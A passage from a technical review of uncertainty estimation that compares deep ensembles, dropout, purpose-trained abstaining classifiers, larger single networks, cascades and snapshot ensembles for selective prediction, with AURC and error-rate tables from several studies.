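| iWildCam (wild animals), familiar | 62.3 | 52.6 | 86.1 | 113 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 70.2 | 67.0 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 69.0 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 9.77 | 18.2 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides), shifted | 143 | 151 | 62.5 | 304 |

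Dropout helped the convolutional networks in four of these five tests, but it made the transformer much worse on all three sets of corrupted or shifted images. Averaging several predictions does not guarantee an improvement. This evidence does not necessarily apply to deep ensembles, because Fort and colleagues found that dropout produces much less varied predictions than training from separate random starts.

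Jaeger and colleagues' conclusion that softmax is hard to beat applies mainly to methods that replace the softmax score with something else, such as ConfidNet. They counted the maximum probability after dropout averaging as one of the softmax baselines, and the averaged confidence of a deep ensemble is the same kind of score, taken from a different classifier.

Disagreement scores did no better here than in the earlier comparisons. On unseen classes in iWildCam, mutual information gave the convolutional network an AURC of 218, worse than the 175 from the average entropy of the individual dropout passes. In theory, mutual information should be most useful on such classes, and average entropy is supposed to measure only data uncertainty.

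### One ordinary network against five

By 2023, some papers on selective prediction were leaving deep ensembles out of their comparisons because they take so much compute. Ding and colleagues compared ensembles with other methods on the same six datasets they had used to test the theory. They used a convolutional network for the images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for the text. They also tested three methods that train a network specifically for selective prediction.

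The first, Deep Gamblers, gives the network an extra output for abstaining. Training maximises the average of

$$\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{o}\right),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $o$ is a number the user chooses. With $o = 2.2$, the value used for CIFAR-10, probability placed on abstaining earns 45% as much credit as probability placed on the correct class. The network can therefore limit its losses on an input it finds hard.

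Self-adaptive training (SAT) also adds an abstention output, but it uses the network's predictions during training to determine which examples to abstain on. Each training example has a weight $t$ that starts at 1. After every pass through the data, the weight becomes $0.99\,t + 0.01\,p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the labelled class. If $p_y$ stays at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.43 after a hundred updates. The loss puts a weight of $t$ on learning the label and $1 - t$ on abstaining, so labels that the network cannot fit consistently with the rest of the data gradually have less influence on training.

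The third method, Reg-curr, changes the loss function but keeps the maximum softmax probability as its score. The table gives AURC in units of 0.0001, averaged over three trials. The last two columns show the best result from any of the three purpose-trained methods.

| Dataset | One ordinary network | Five ordinary networks | Reduction | Best purpose-trained network | Best purpose-trained ensemble |
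|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.1 | 51.2 | 23% | 67.1 | 53.5 (Reg-curr) |
| CIFAR-100 | 793.1 | 672.5 | 15% | 807.3 | 714.2 (Reg-curr) |
| SVHN | 46.7 | 37.1 | 21% | 35.0 | 32.4 (SAT) |
| MRPC (text) | 654.3 | 561.3 | 14% | 695.6 | 563.0 (SAT) |
| QNLI (text) | 221.5 | 173.3 | 22% | 201.0 | 171.9 (Reg-curr) |
| MNLI (text) | 515.3 | 465.2 | 10% | 496.8 | 451.9 (Reg-curr) |

(In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question.)

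An ensemble of five ordinary networks did better than one ordinary network on every dataset. It also beat each individual network trained to abstain, except SAT on SVHN. The comparison is uneven because it sets five networks against one, but it suggests that training a network to abstain does not usually replace averaging several networks. The result is least certain on MRPC, where single networks and ensembles differed by 93, with standard deviations across trials of 68 and 56 respectively.

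Averaging also helped the purpose-trained networks, so the fairest comparison is between ensembles of the same size. In that comparison, the ordinary ensemble came first on three datasets and a purpose-trained one on the other three, though the differences on QNLI and MRPC are smaller than the variation between trials. Purpose-trained ensembles won most clearly on SVHN, with SAT, and on MNLI, with both SAT and Reg-curr. SAT scored 454.4 on MNLI.

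### Equal accuracy, different ranking

Averaging can lower AURC by reducing errors or by ranking them better, and the AURC reductions do not separate these effects. Comparing ensembles with nearly equal error rates makes differences in ranking easier to see. The table shows selective risk on MNLI for three ensembles of five members each.

| Coverage | Ordinary | SAT | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
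| 100% | 15.04% | 15.03% | 14.82% |
| 80% | 7.93% | 8.26% | 9.62% |
| 70% | 5.81% | 5.81% | 8.03% |
| 60% | 4.28% | 4.08% | 6.41% |
| 40% | 2.69% | 2.08% | 3.57% |

Deep Gamblers made the fewest errors at full coverage but had by far the highest selective risk at the lower coverages, so its worse AURC of 569.4 must come from how it ranks its predictions by confidence. The ordinary and SAT ensembles made almost the same number of errors at full coverage but ranked them differently. The ordinary ensemble is the better choice for answering 80% of inputs, and the SAT ensemble is better for answering 40%.

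The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10. At 80% coverage, the ordinary ensemble had a lower selective risk than SAT (0.45% against 0.63%). At 10% and 20% coverage, the SAT ensemble made no errors in any of the three trials, while the ordinary ensemble had error rates of 0.10% and 0.12%. Averaging cannot remove a confident mistake that all the members share, so changing how each member learns could plausibly help with these cases. But an error rate of 0.10% at 10% coverage is only about one image, so this difference is weak evidence.

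These comparisons hold the number of members fixed, so they don't directly test the effect of averaging. Ding and colleagues also compared an ensemble with a larger single network that made about as many errors, and the ensemble had a much lower AURC. Better ranking therefore seems to have contributed to the ensemble's advantage, at least on CIFAR-10.

### How label noise affected SVHN

SVHN was the only dataset where a single network trained specifically for selective prediction beat the ordinary ensemble. Ding and colleagues suspected this was because SVHN has many wrong labels. Ordinary training keeps pushing the network to fit a wrong label, such as an 8 on a photograph of a 3, whereas SAT gives that label less weight over time.

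To test this, they retrained both methods on the cleaned version of SVHN described earlier. The table gives the AURC on the cleaned data in units of 0.0001.

| Members | Ordinary | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

With five members, the ordinary ensemble moved slightly ahead, which Ding and colleagues take as evidence that label noise explains its earlier defeat. The experiment only partly supports this explanation. The final difference is only 0.4, with no measure of variation between trials, and SAT kept a clear lead for single networks even after the cleaning. Because the researchers cleaned both the training and test images, the results also do not show how much of the ordinary ensemble's original handicap came from learning wrong labels and how much from being scored against them.

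The table shows that the two approaches overlap. Going from one member to five cut AURC by almost half for the ordinary method but by only 13% for SAT. If each network already avoids many confident mistakes, averaging has fewer left to remove.

### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Six datasets is a small sample for ranking general-purpose methods. Pugnana and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that earlier studies of selective classification had compared at most seven methods on at most ten datasets, mostly of images. Their benchmark covered 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets, with both two-class and multi-class tasks.

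The benchmark's methods included Deep Gamblers, SAT and SelectiveNet. SelectiveNet trains a classifier and a selection function together for a chosen coverage. If the target is 80%, it minimises the error on the inputs it accepts and adds a penalty if it accepts fewer than 80%. The benchmark also tested combinations, such as a network trained with SAT's loss but thresholded on its maximum softmax probability.

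Two of the 18 methods were ensembles. One scored inputs by the entropy of the networks' outputs, and the other by the mean of the networks' individual confidences. As defined, neither score is the averaged confidence that Ding and colleagues used, so the two studies tested slightly different methods.

Pugnana and colleagues set each threshold on held-out data to reach a target coverage. They then compared the methods on criteria including the error rate on accepted inputs, how close the actual coverage came to the target, whether the method rejected one class disproportionately, and how it behaved on out-of-distribution inputs. No method, including ensembles, was clearly best. Most methods did not differ significantly from one another across the tasks, and the best choice depended on which criterion mattered to the user.

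This result counts against any claim that ensembles are always the best option, but it is weaker evidence that all the methods are equally good. A test across many datasets can miss a modest improvement, and a 10% to 23% reduction in AURC would be worth having in some applications. The benchmark also gives a reason not to choose a method on AURC alone, since a method can make few errors on the cases it answers and still reject far more cases from one class than from another.

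### Which causes of error an ensemble can reduce

A ranking of methods does not explain what is holding each one back. Rabanser and Papernot addressed this in 2025 by splitting a classifier's shortfall from perfect selective prediction into several causes. Their reference point is an oracle that has the same classifier but accepts all its correct predictions before any wrong ones. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, the oracle's accuracy at coverage $c$ is

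$$\overline{\text{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

The gap $\Delta(c)$ is the oracle's accuracy minus the real system's accuracy at the same coverage. Adding up the gap over all coverages gives excess AURC. When the coverage is no higher than the classifier's accuracy, the gap is the selective risk. For example, Ding and colleagues' ordinary ensemble was 94.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 and had a selective risk of 1.68% at 90% coverage, so its gap at that coverage was 1.68 percentage points.

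Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap measured on test data is, with high probability, no larger than the sum of five terms:

$$\text{gap} \le \text{noise} + \text{approximation} + \text{ranking} + \text{sampling} + \text{other}.$$

The table explains the terms. The decomposition applies to any selective classifier, so the last column is based on the terms' definitions and the experiments above.

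| Term | Cause | Can an ensemble reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Some accepted inputs are ambiguous or have noisy labels, so even the best possible classifier would make errors on them | Only by accepting fewer of these inputs |
| Approximation | The classifier falls short of the best possible one | Yes, where averaging corrects wrong answers |
| Ranking | The score accepts inputs that are less likely to be right than some it rejects | Yes, where averaging lowers confidence in the right places |
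| Sampling | The test set is finite | No |
| Other | Training was imperfect, or the data has shifted | Sometimes |

The ranking term is the difference between the average chance of being right on the inputs the system should have accepted and the average on the inputs it did accept. Suppose a classifier must answer two of four inputs, and its answers have a 99%, 95%, 70% and 60% chance of being right. The best choice is the first two, which average 97%. If the classifier is overconfident about the last input and accepts it instead of the second, the average falls to 79.5%, so the ranking term is 17.5 percentage points.

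With two classes, temperature scaling would leave this choice unchanged, but averaging can change it. If the other members assign low confidence to the last input, the ensemble's confidence in it drops, and the system can accept the second input instead. Rabanser and Papernot argue more generally that combining diverse models can reorder predictions, an advantage over methods that only rescale the scores.

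The terms overlap, so they are not separate shares of the total. If the prediction for the fourth input has only a 60% chance of being right because the input itself is ambiguous, accepting it adds to both the noise term and the ranking term. An ensemble that rejects it would reduce both terms, even though the input would be just as ambiguous.

Adding ensemble members cannot make up for a small test set. The sampling term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. For bad labels, Rabanser and Papernot recommend collecting repeated labels or using loss functions that tolerate noise, which are more direct remedies than averaging. This recommendation fits SAT's success on SVHN. For distribution shift, they recommend adapting the model to the new data. Ovadia and colleagues' results suggest that an ensemble can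 soften the effects of a shift, but its accuracy still fell as the distortions became stronger.

### A ranking gain without a clear accuracy gain

In the small Pap smear study by Albzour and Lam, discussed earlier for its calibration results, most of the ensemble's benefit seems to come from ranking. The researchers averaged the predictions of two transformers with different architectures and compared the result with the more accurate of the two. Over all the test images, the ensemble made 25 errors and the single network made 31.

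The measured AURC was 0.0022 for the ensemble and 0.0045 for the single network. If each had ranked its errors perfectly, the values would have been about 0.0004 and 0.0006. Fewer errors would therefore explain about 0.0002 of the 0.0023 reduction, and better ranking would explain the rest. This split is only approximate, because excess AURC also varies with accuracy.

The difference was large at low coverage. When Albzour and Lam pooled all the test predictions, the ensemble accepted 72.8% of them before its first error, compared with 18.3% for the single network. These figures are fragile, because one very confident mistake can determine either of them. The AURC result is more reliable, because the ensemble had the lower value in all five folds.

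The ensemble mistook fewer normal cells for abnormal ones than the single network did (11 versus 21), but it missed more abnormal cells (14 versus 10). AURC counts both kinds of error equally, although a missed abnormality is usually the more serious mistake in cancer screening.

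## Several networks or one larger network at the same cost

The comparisons so far were mostly between an ensemble and a single network the size of one member. The compute used to train five networks could instead train one network several times larger, which would usually also be more accurate than a single member. A larger network can match an ensemble on accuracy and on the quality of its probabilities. The evidence on selective risk is more limited and tends to favour ensembles, at least for networks that are already fairly large. An ensemble's compute is also easier to reduce, because a system can run the extra members only on the inputs where they are likely to change the decision.

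### What M members cost

An ensemble of $M$ members needs $M$ times as much training, storage and computation per prediction as one member. Training the members in parallel takes less time but the same total computation. Researchers usually measure the computation per prediction in multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each consisting of one multiplication and one addition.

A ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, needs 4.09 billion multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per image, so two need 8.18 billion. In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis measured 826 images a second for one network and 439 for two run in sequence on the same graphics processor.

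The compute a larger network needs depends on how it is enlarged. A convolutional layer with $a$ input channels and $b$ filters of size 3 by 3 has $9ab$ weights. Doubling the width of the whole network doubles both $a$ and $b$, which quadruples the layer's weights and MACs. A network twice as wide therefore needs about as much compute as four networks of the original width.

### Why each new member adds less

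The Brier score shows how quickly the benefit of extra members shrinks. For one input, it is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities $p$ and a vector $y$ that has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Splitting each member's distance from $y$ into its distance from the average $\bar p$ and the average's distance from $y$ gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert p^{(m)} - y\right\rVert^2 = \left\lVert \bar p - y\right\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert p^{(m)} - \bar p\right\rVert^2.$$

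The cross terms cancel because the members' differences from their own average sum to zero. The last term is the variance score $d_{\text{var}}$ from the section on disagreement. The members' mean Brier score minus the ensemble's Brier score is therefore exactly the variance among the members. (Abe and colleagues, who use this identity, print the subtraction the other way round, which would make the variance negative.)

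For example, suppose there are two classes, and two ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true class. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The ensemble's probability is 0.5, and its score is 0.50. The difference of 0.32 is the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.16 for each class, summed over the two classes.

The same algebra gives the expected score of an ensemble of any size. If the members are independent runs of one training procedure on the same data, then

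$$\mathbb{E}[B_M] = B_\infty + \frac{V}{M},$$

where $B_\infty$ is the score of an infinitely large ensemble and $V$ is the variance of a single run around that ensemble's prediction. This is a power law in $M$ with an exponent of −1. Two members give half of all the improvement that averaging can ever give, and five give 80%.

No such theorem covers AURC, but some measured AURC values follow a similar curve. The table shows Ding and colleagues' results on the cleaned SVHN data, in units of 0.0001. The last column gives values from the curve $a + b/M$ that passes through the results for one and five members, so only the three results in between test it.

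| Members | Share of the possible Brier gain | Measured AURC | AURC on the $1/M$ curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 67% | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 75% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 90% | – | – |
| 20 | 95% | – | – |

The ImageNet error rates that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported for one, five and ten networks fit such a curve just as well.

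Ding and colleagues also trained ensembles of up to 20 members on CIFAR-10, using ordinary training, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training. In most cases AURC kept falling as they added members, but by less each time. They conclude that a small ensemble already does well and that enlarging a big one is inefficient. On the Brier curve, adding a second network gives half of the possible gain, while adding ten networks to an ensemble of ten gives 5% of it.

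### The case for one larger network

Abe and colleagues argue that a suitable single network can provide everything people value in an ensemble. They rely partly on the earlier finding that the members' disagreement adds almost no information about distribution shift beyond their average uncertainty, so it gives ensembles no warning signal that a single network lacks.

They then measured how much the Brier score on each test image improved when a single ResNet-18, a small image classifier, was replaced by either an ensemble of four ResNet-18s or one much wider network, a WideResNet-18-4. The two systems had nearly identical average Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same classes. They also improved on mostly the same images, with a correlation between their per-image improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

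Some of that correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured against the same small network. Both systems have more room to improve on images that the small network got badly wrong. To check for this, Abe and colleagues made the same comparison between two ensembles of similar performance and between two single networks. The ensemble and the wide network were about as similar as the two systems in each of these control pairs. The result also held for an ensemble of VGG-11s, another small architecture.

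By the Brier identity, the variance among the members on an input equals the amount by which averaging their predictions improves the Brier score. If a larger network improves on the same inputs, then the members disagree mainly on inputs for which a small network lacks capacity.

Their last test concerns distribution shift. Earlier studies had found that a single network's accuracy on familiar images closely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better on shifted images than this relationship predicts. Their comparison included 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 existing ImageNet networks, along with ensembles built from networks of one architecture or several. The ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks, and the slopes of the trend lines for accuracy differed by at most 1%.

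Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles were the most accurate method on distorted images. This finding still holds for networks of equal size, but a single network that was as accurate as the ensemble on clean images would probably have done about as well on the distorted ones.

Abe and colleagues matched the systems on performance rather than compute, and they do not claim that the larger network needs less compute. They note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and say that the choice may depend on the budget for training and prediction.

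### Equal Brier scores with different rankings

These experiments measured error rate, Brier score, negative log-likelihood (the cross-entropy on test data) and calibration error. They did not measure selective risk, and two systems can have the same accuracy and Brier score but rank their errors differently.

Suppose two systems each answer six two-class questions and get one wrong. System P has a confidence of 0.8 in four of its right answers, 0.6 in the fifth and 0.7 in the wrong answer. System Q has a confidence of 0.7 in all five right answers and 0.6 in the wrong one. Both are 83% accurate and have an average Brier score of 0.27. If each withholds its least confident answer, system Q withholds its mistake and has a selective risk of zero, while system P withholds a right answer and has a selective risk of 20%.

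The Brier score is especially insensitive to the order of very confident predictions. With two classes, a right answer scores 0.0008 at a confidence of 0.98 and 0.000002 at 0.999, a difference that would hardly show in an average of 0.084. But a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 ranks above the right answer at 0.98 and below the one at 0.999.

The image-by-image correlations make it more plausible that the two systems would reject similar inputs. But a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variance in one system's improvements unexplained by the other's, and the confident mistakes that matter most at low coverage are a small share of the images.

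### A wider network that ranked its errors worse

Ding and colleagues directly compared the selective risk of one larger network and an ensemble with about the same total number of weights on CIFAR-10. The larger network was a version of VGG-16, their usual image classifier, with twice as many filters in every convolutional layer and twice as many units in every fully connected hidden layer. It had about four times as many weights as the ordinary version, so the ensemble contained four ordinary networks. AURC is in units of 0.0001.

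| System | Approximate number of weights | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary VGG-16 | 1× | 69.6 |
| One VGG-16 of twice the width | 4× | 89.2 |
| Four ordinary VGG-16s, averaged | 4× | 49.3 |

The wide network and the ensemble had similar error rates when they answered every input, and similar selective risks at high coverage. At low coverage, the wide network's selective risk was much higher. Its AURC was worse than even a single ordinary network's.

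The error rates were similar, so nearly all of the gap of 40 in AURC between the wide network and the ensemble must come from ranking. A classifier with error rate $e$ that ranked its errors perfectly would have an AURC of about $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$. At the 5.3% error rate of Ding and colleagues' five-member ensemble on CIFAR-10, that is about 14. Most of each system's AURC therefore came from imperfect ranking, and this excess was about twice as large for the wide network as for the ensemble.

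This is the clearest evidence against extending Abe and colleagues' conclusion to selective prediction, but it comes from one architecture on one small dataset. The table gives no variation between trials, but in the main experiments the AURC of a single ordinary network had a standard deviation of 5.6 over three trials, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 40. An unlucky training run, or settings that suited the ordinary network better than the wide one, could still explain part of the gap.

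### Can a correction repair the larger network?

The wide network might also have contained better information about its errors than its maximum softmax probability showed. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, found many such networks among 84 ImageNet classifiers. Their most extreme case was EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large and accurate network that had the worst error-detection AUROC in Galil and colleagues' survey. Its selective risk never fell below 5%, and at low coverage the risk rose as the network answered fewer inputs.

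The correction leaves the network and its predictions alone and calculates a new confidence score from the logits:

$$c_{\text{norm}}(x) = \frac{\max_k \left(z_k - \bar z\right)}{\left(\sum_{k}\left|z_k - \bar z\right|^p\right)^{1/p}},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit for that input. The user tries several values of $p$ on held-out images and keeps the one with the lowest AURC. If none clearly improves on the maximum softmax probability, the user keeps the original score. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose a nearly optimal $p$.

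Cattelan and Silva trace the problem to a kind of underconfidence, in which a network gives too much probability to classes it has effectively ruled out. In the four-class example used earlier for temperature scaling, the maximum softmax probability ranks image A, whose top two classes are almost tied, above image B, whose top class has a clear lead. With $p = 2$, the corrected scores are 0.51 for A and 0.87 for B, so B now ranks higher.

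Normalized AURC allows comparison between networks with different error rates. It is the excess AURC divided by the value it would have if the scores were random, so 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The table shows normalized AURC for EfficientNet-V2-XL and for an ordinary VGG16 trained on ImageNet.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
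| The same, with temperature chosen by likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| The same, with temperature chosen by AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Normalized maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, using the normalized logit removed 62% of the excess, and the network could then reach an error rate of 2% while answering 55.3% of inputs. Temperature scaling usually barely affects selective prediction, but the temperature results here are an exception. None of the methods tested gave a worthwhile improvement on VGG16.

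Correcting the scores clearly improved results for 58 of the 84 networks. After correction, ranking the networks by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation close to 1. If the same held for ensembles, an ensemble and a single network of equal accuracy would have about the same AURC once both had suitable scores. Abe and colleagues' conclusion would then apply to selective prediction too, and the wide VGG-16's poor result would be due to a bad score rather than a limit on single networks.

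There are two reasons to doubt that the correction would have closed that gap. Cattelan and Silva suspect that modern training methods that soften the labels, such as mixup, cause the underconfidence, whereas Ding and colleagues used a simpler recipe with random cropping and flipping. Also, the one VGG network in the table above was among those that needed no correction, though it was an ordinary VGG16 on a different dataset and so is weak evidence about a wider one on CIFAR-10.

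A fair test would apply the correction to both the ensemble and the larger network, because averaging can itself make an ensemble underconfident. Cattelan and Silva left ensembles out, partly because of the compute they need at prediction time. Until someone runs that test, the VGG-16 result is good evidence about the usual softmax score but weaker evidence about what a larger network could achieve with a better score.

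The correction also worked under distribution shift. Cattelan and Silva measured what share of corrupted images a ResNet-50 could answer while matching its 80.8% accuracy on clean images. At the second of five corruption strengths, it could answer 52.3% with the ordinary score and 58.6% with the corrected one. Since the correction needs only one network, it is worth trying before adding a second.

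### Equal computation on ImageNet

Xia and Bouganis compared ensembles with larger networks on selective prediction. They trained five sizes of EfficientNet, from B0 to B4, and five sizes of MobileNet-V2, a family designed for devices with little computing power. For each size, they also trained a second network and averaged the two networks' predictions. They measured the highest coverage that kept selective risk at 5%, and the selective risk at 80% coverage, then plotted both against the number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per image.

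Two small networks were slightly worse than one larger network at low computation, but two networks were better at high computation. This is plausibly because extra capacity improves a small network more than a large one, so as networks grow, adding a second one eventually helps more than enlarging the first.

Larger single networks generally did better at selective prediction in these experiments, so the wide VGG-16's failure to improve on the ordinary one does not generalize. The ensembles' advantage at equal cost was modest compared with the gap on CIFAR-10. These experiments are more useful than the CIFAR-10 comparison for choosing between an ensemble and a larger network, because they cover ten network sizes on a large dataset and measure selective risk at operating points that a real system might use.

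Xia and Bouganis also tested how well networks separate images outside the ImageNet classes from images within them. Making a network larger did not reliably help, and for EfficientNet it sometimes made detection worse on a set of plant photographs. Ensembles reliably did better than their own members. The researchers averaged the members' individual uncertainties, so the benefit did not depend on measuring disagreement among them.

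That result suggests that a larger network does not replace an ensemble in every respect. It does not directly contradict Abe and colleagues, whose shifted images belonged to the same classes as the training data.

Two EfficientNets consistently outperformed one larger network that used the same amount of computation when the system had to reject both mistakes and unfamiliar images. Half of the test images were unfamiliar, a much higher share than many systems would receive.

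### Running the second network only near the threshold

An ensemble can run as a cascade, which starts with one network and runs the next only if needed. *Wisdom of Committees* had already shown that cascades can make ensembles more efficient than larger single networks when the goal is accuracy. Its cascades stop when the prediction so far is confident enough and otherwise run another member.

This rule is wasteful for selective prediction because it uses the extra computation on the least confident inputs, most of which the system will reject anyway. In Xia and Bouganis' test with two EfficientNet-B2s, accuracy over all inputs rose quickly as the cascade passed more images to the second network. But coverage at 5% risk barely changed until the cascade also passed on inputs near the accept/reject threshold.

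Their alternative runs the second network only on inputs close to that threshold. For two members, it works as follows:

1. On held-out images, find the confidence threshold at which the first member meets the requirement, such as a selective risk of 5%.
2. Rank the held-out images by the first member's confidence, and set a window from 10 percentiles below the threshold to 10 percentiles above it.
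3. Run the first member on each new input. If its confidence falls outside the window, keep its prediction and its score.
4. If its confidence falls inside the window, run the second member and average the two members' probabilities. Use the averaged prediction and the averaged confidence.
5. Accept or reject the input by comparing its score with a final threshold, chosen on the held-out images from the scores of the whole cascade.

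Suppose the first member's threshold accepts 542 of 1,000 images. The window then covers ranks 443 to 642. The 442 most confident images and the 358 least confident ones need only one network, and the other 200 need two. That makes 1,200 network runs instead of 2,000. In general, a cascade that passes on a share $q$ of its inputs uses $1 + q$ times as much compute as one network.

With more than two members, each stage except the last has its own window. Xia and Bouganis also applied the method to MSDNet, a single network with classifiers at several depths, where it similarly improved the balance between coverage and computation.

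### What the ResNet-50 cascade saved

The table compares the cascade with one ResNet-50, a full ensemble of two, and Packed-Ensembles, which fit several small networks inside one larger network. It lists the delay for a single image on a CPU and the speed for batches of 256 images on a GPU.

| System | Coverage at 5% risk | Risk at 80% coverage | Billion MACs per image | Images per second | Delay |
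|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 12.9% | 4.09 | 826 | 39.7 ms |
| Two networks | 57.5% | 11.7% | 8.18 | 439 | 84.2 ms |
| Cascade of two | 57.0% | 11.9% | 4.91 | 687 | 50.6 ms |
| Packed-Ensemble of four | 53.7% | 12.7% | 9.29 | 335 | 67.6 ms |

The cascade provided 2.8 of the full ensemble's 3.3 points of extra coverage, with 20% more computation than one network. On real hardware, it increased the delay by 27% and processed 17% fewer images per second, so it kept most of the theoretical saving.

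Cascades gave better selective prediction than single networks that used the same amount of computation. This held at every level of computation that Xia and Bouganis tested, including the low end, where full ensembles had been slightly worse than single networks. A cascade of two EfficientNet-B2s had about the same coverage at 5% risk as one EfficientNet-B4, with less than 30% of the MACs.

These savings apply only to prediction. The cascade still requires training two networks, so it suits a system that trains once and then makes many predictions. It also needs as much storage as a full ensemble of the two, so it doesn't help when storage is the main constraint.

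A cascade is also built for one operating point. Near the threshold, its risk-coverage curve is close to the full ensemble's, but further away it approaches the single network's, because only one member has scored the inputs there. Xia and Bouganis therefore warn against judging a cascade by AURC. A hospital that later wanted a lower error rate would need to choose a new window.

The window also limits which mistakes averaging can catch. If the first member is wrong but confident enough to put the input above the window, the system doesn't run the second member. A full ensemble might have lowered the confidence enough to reject the answer. This matters little when the system accepts half its inputs at a 5% error rate, since that rate leaves room for a few very confident mistakes. It could matter more in a system that must avoid nearly all errors.

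### Why distribution shift can slow a cascade

The window holds 20% of new inputs only if their scores are distributed like those of the held-out inputs. Unfamiliar images usually get lower confidence scores, and many of them may fall inside the window. If 20% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones fall inside it, the cascade uses 1.2 times as much compute as one network on familiar images alone, but 1.4 times as much when half the images are unfamiliar.

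Xia and Bouganis saw this slowdown most clearly in out-of-distribution detection with a threshold that kept 95% of familiar images. That threshold falls among the lowest familiar scores, close to where the scores of unfamiliar images tend to cluster. In some of these tests, the cascade lost its advantage over a larger single network.

They fixed this by setting the window from the mixture of images the system was receiving, so that it again covered 10 percentiles on either side of the threshold. The adjusted cascades matched or beat single networks that used the same amount of compute in every detection test. The adjustment uses only confidence scores, so a deployed system could keep it up to date without labels. It restores the cascade's speed but cannot guarantee the original error rate, because checking how often the accepted answers are wrong requires labelled examples from the new data.

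## Ensembles collected from a single training run

A cascade reduces the computation an ensemble needs for each prediction, but it still requires training every member. Several other methods reduce training by saving copies of one network at different points in a single training run and using them as members. These ensembles usually beat a single network trained for the same time, but matching a few separately trained networks can take dozens of copies. The copies can also provide a rejection score for the final network without any averaging.

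### Restarting the learning rate

Snapshot ensembles, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, introduced, change only the learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step moves the weights. Ordinary training starts with a high rate and lowers it as training goes on. Snapshot ensembling divides training into $M$ cycles and lowers the rate almost to zero in each one:

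$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\text{mod}(t-1, \lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}\right) + 1\right).$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the highest rate, $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the total number of steps. The mod term counts the steps since the cycle began. If a cycle lasts 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and $\alpha_0$ is 0.2, the rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1 after 20 epochs and 0.03 after 30, and is close to zero after 40. Then it jumps back to 0.2.

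When the learning rate is low, the steps are small and the network settles into a nearby region of low loss. After the restart, the steps are large enough for the network to leave that region, and the next cycle usually ends in a different one. The method saves a copy of the weights, called a snapshot, at the end of each cycle. To make a prediction, it averages the probabilities from the most recent snapshots, which tend to be the most accurate.

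### What a budget of 200 epochs buys

Huang and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet for 200 epochs, in five cycles of 40 epochs each. The table compares this with ordinary training, in which each network trains for 200 epochs.

| System | Training epochs | Stored networks | Network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Five snapshots | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| Five separate networks | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |

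Using snapshots saves four-fifths of the training but none of the storage or prediction time. A system that trains once and then makes millions of predictions therefore saves little overall. The method is more useful when training takes most of the compute, or when a team retrains its model often.

More cycles give more members but leave each one less time to converge. With 300 epochs on CIFAR-100, a 40-layer DenseNet had an error rate of 22.9% with two cycles, 21.9% with six or eight, and 22.2% with ten. With 90 epochs on ImageNet, two cycles lowered the error rate from 24.0% to 23.3%, but three brought almost no improvement. Huang and colleagues suspect that 30 epochs are too few for a network to converge on such a large dataset.

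### Are the restarts necessary?

The researchers tested this with two control experiments. In one, they trained a network with an ordinary schedule and averaged copies saved at equal intervals. In the other, they kept the cycles but gave the network new random weights at the start of each, which amounts to an ordinary deep ensemble whose members are trained very briefly. The table shows error rates for equal training budgets.

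| System | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 5.52% | 28.02% | 3.74% | 19.25% |
| Copies from ordinary training | 5.49% | 26.97% | 3.80% | 19.30% |
| New random weights each cycle | 6.66% | 24.54% | 4.52% | 18.38% |
| Snapshot ensemble | 5.32% | 24.19% | 3.44% | 17.41% |

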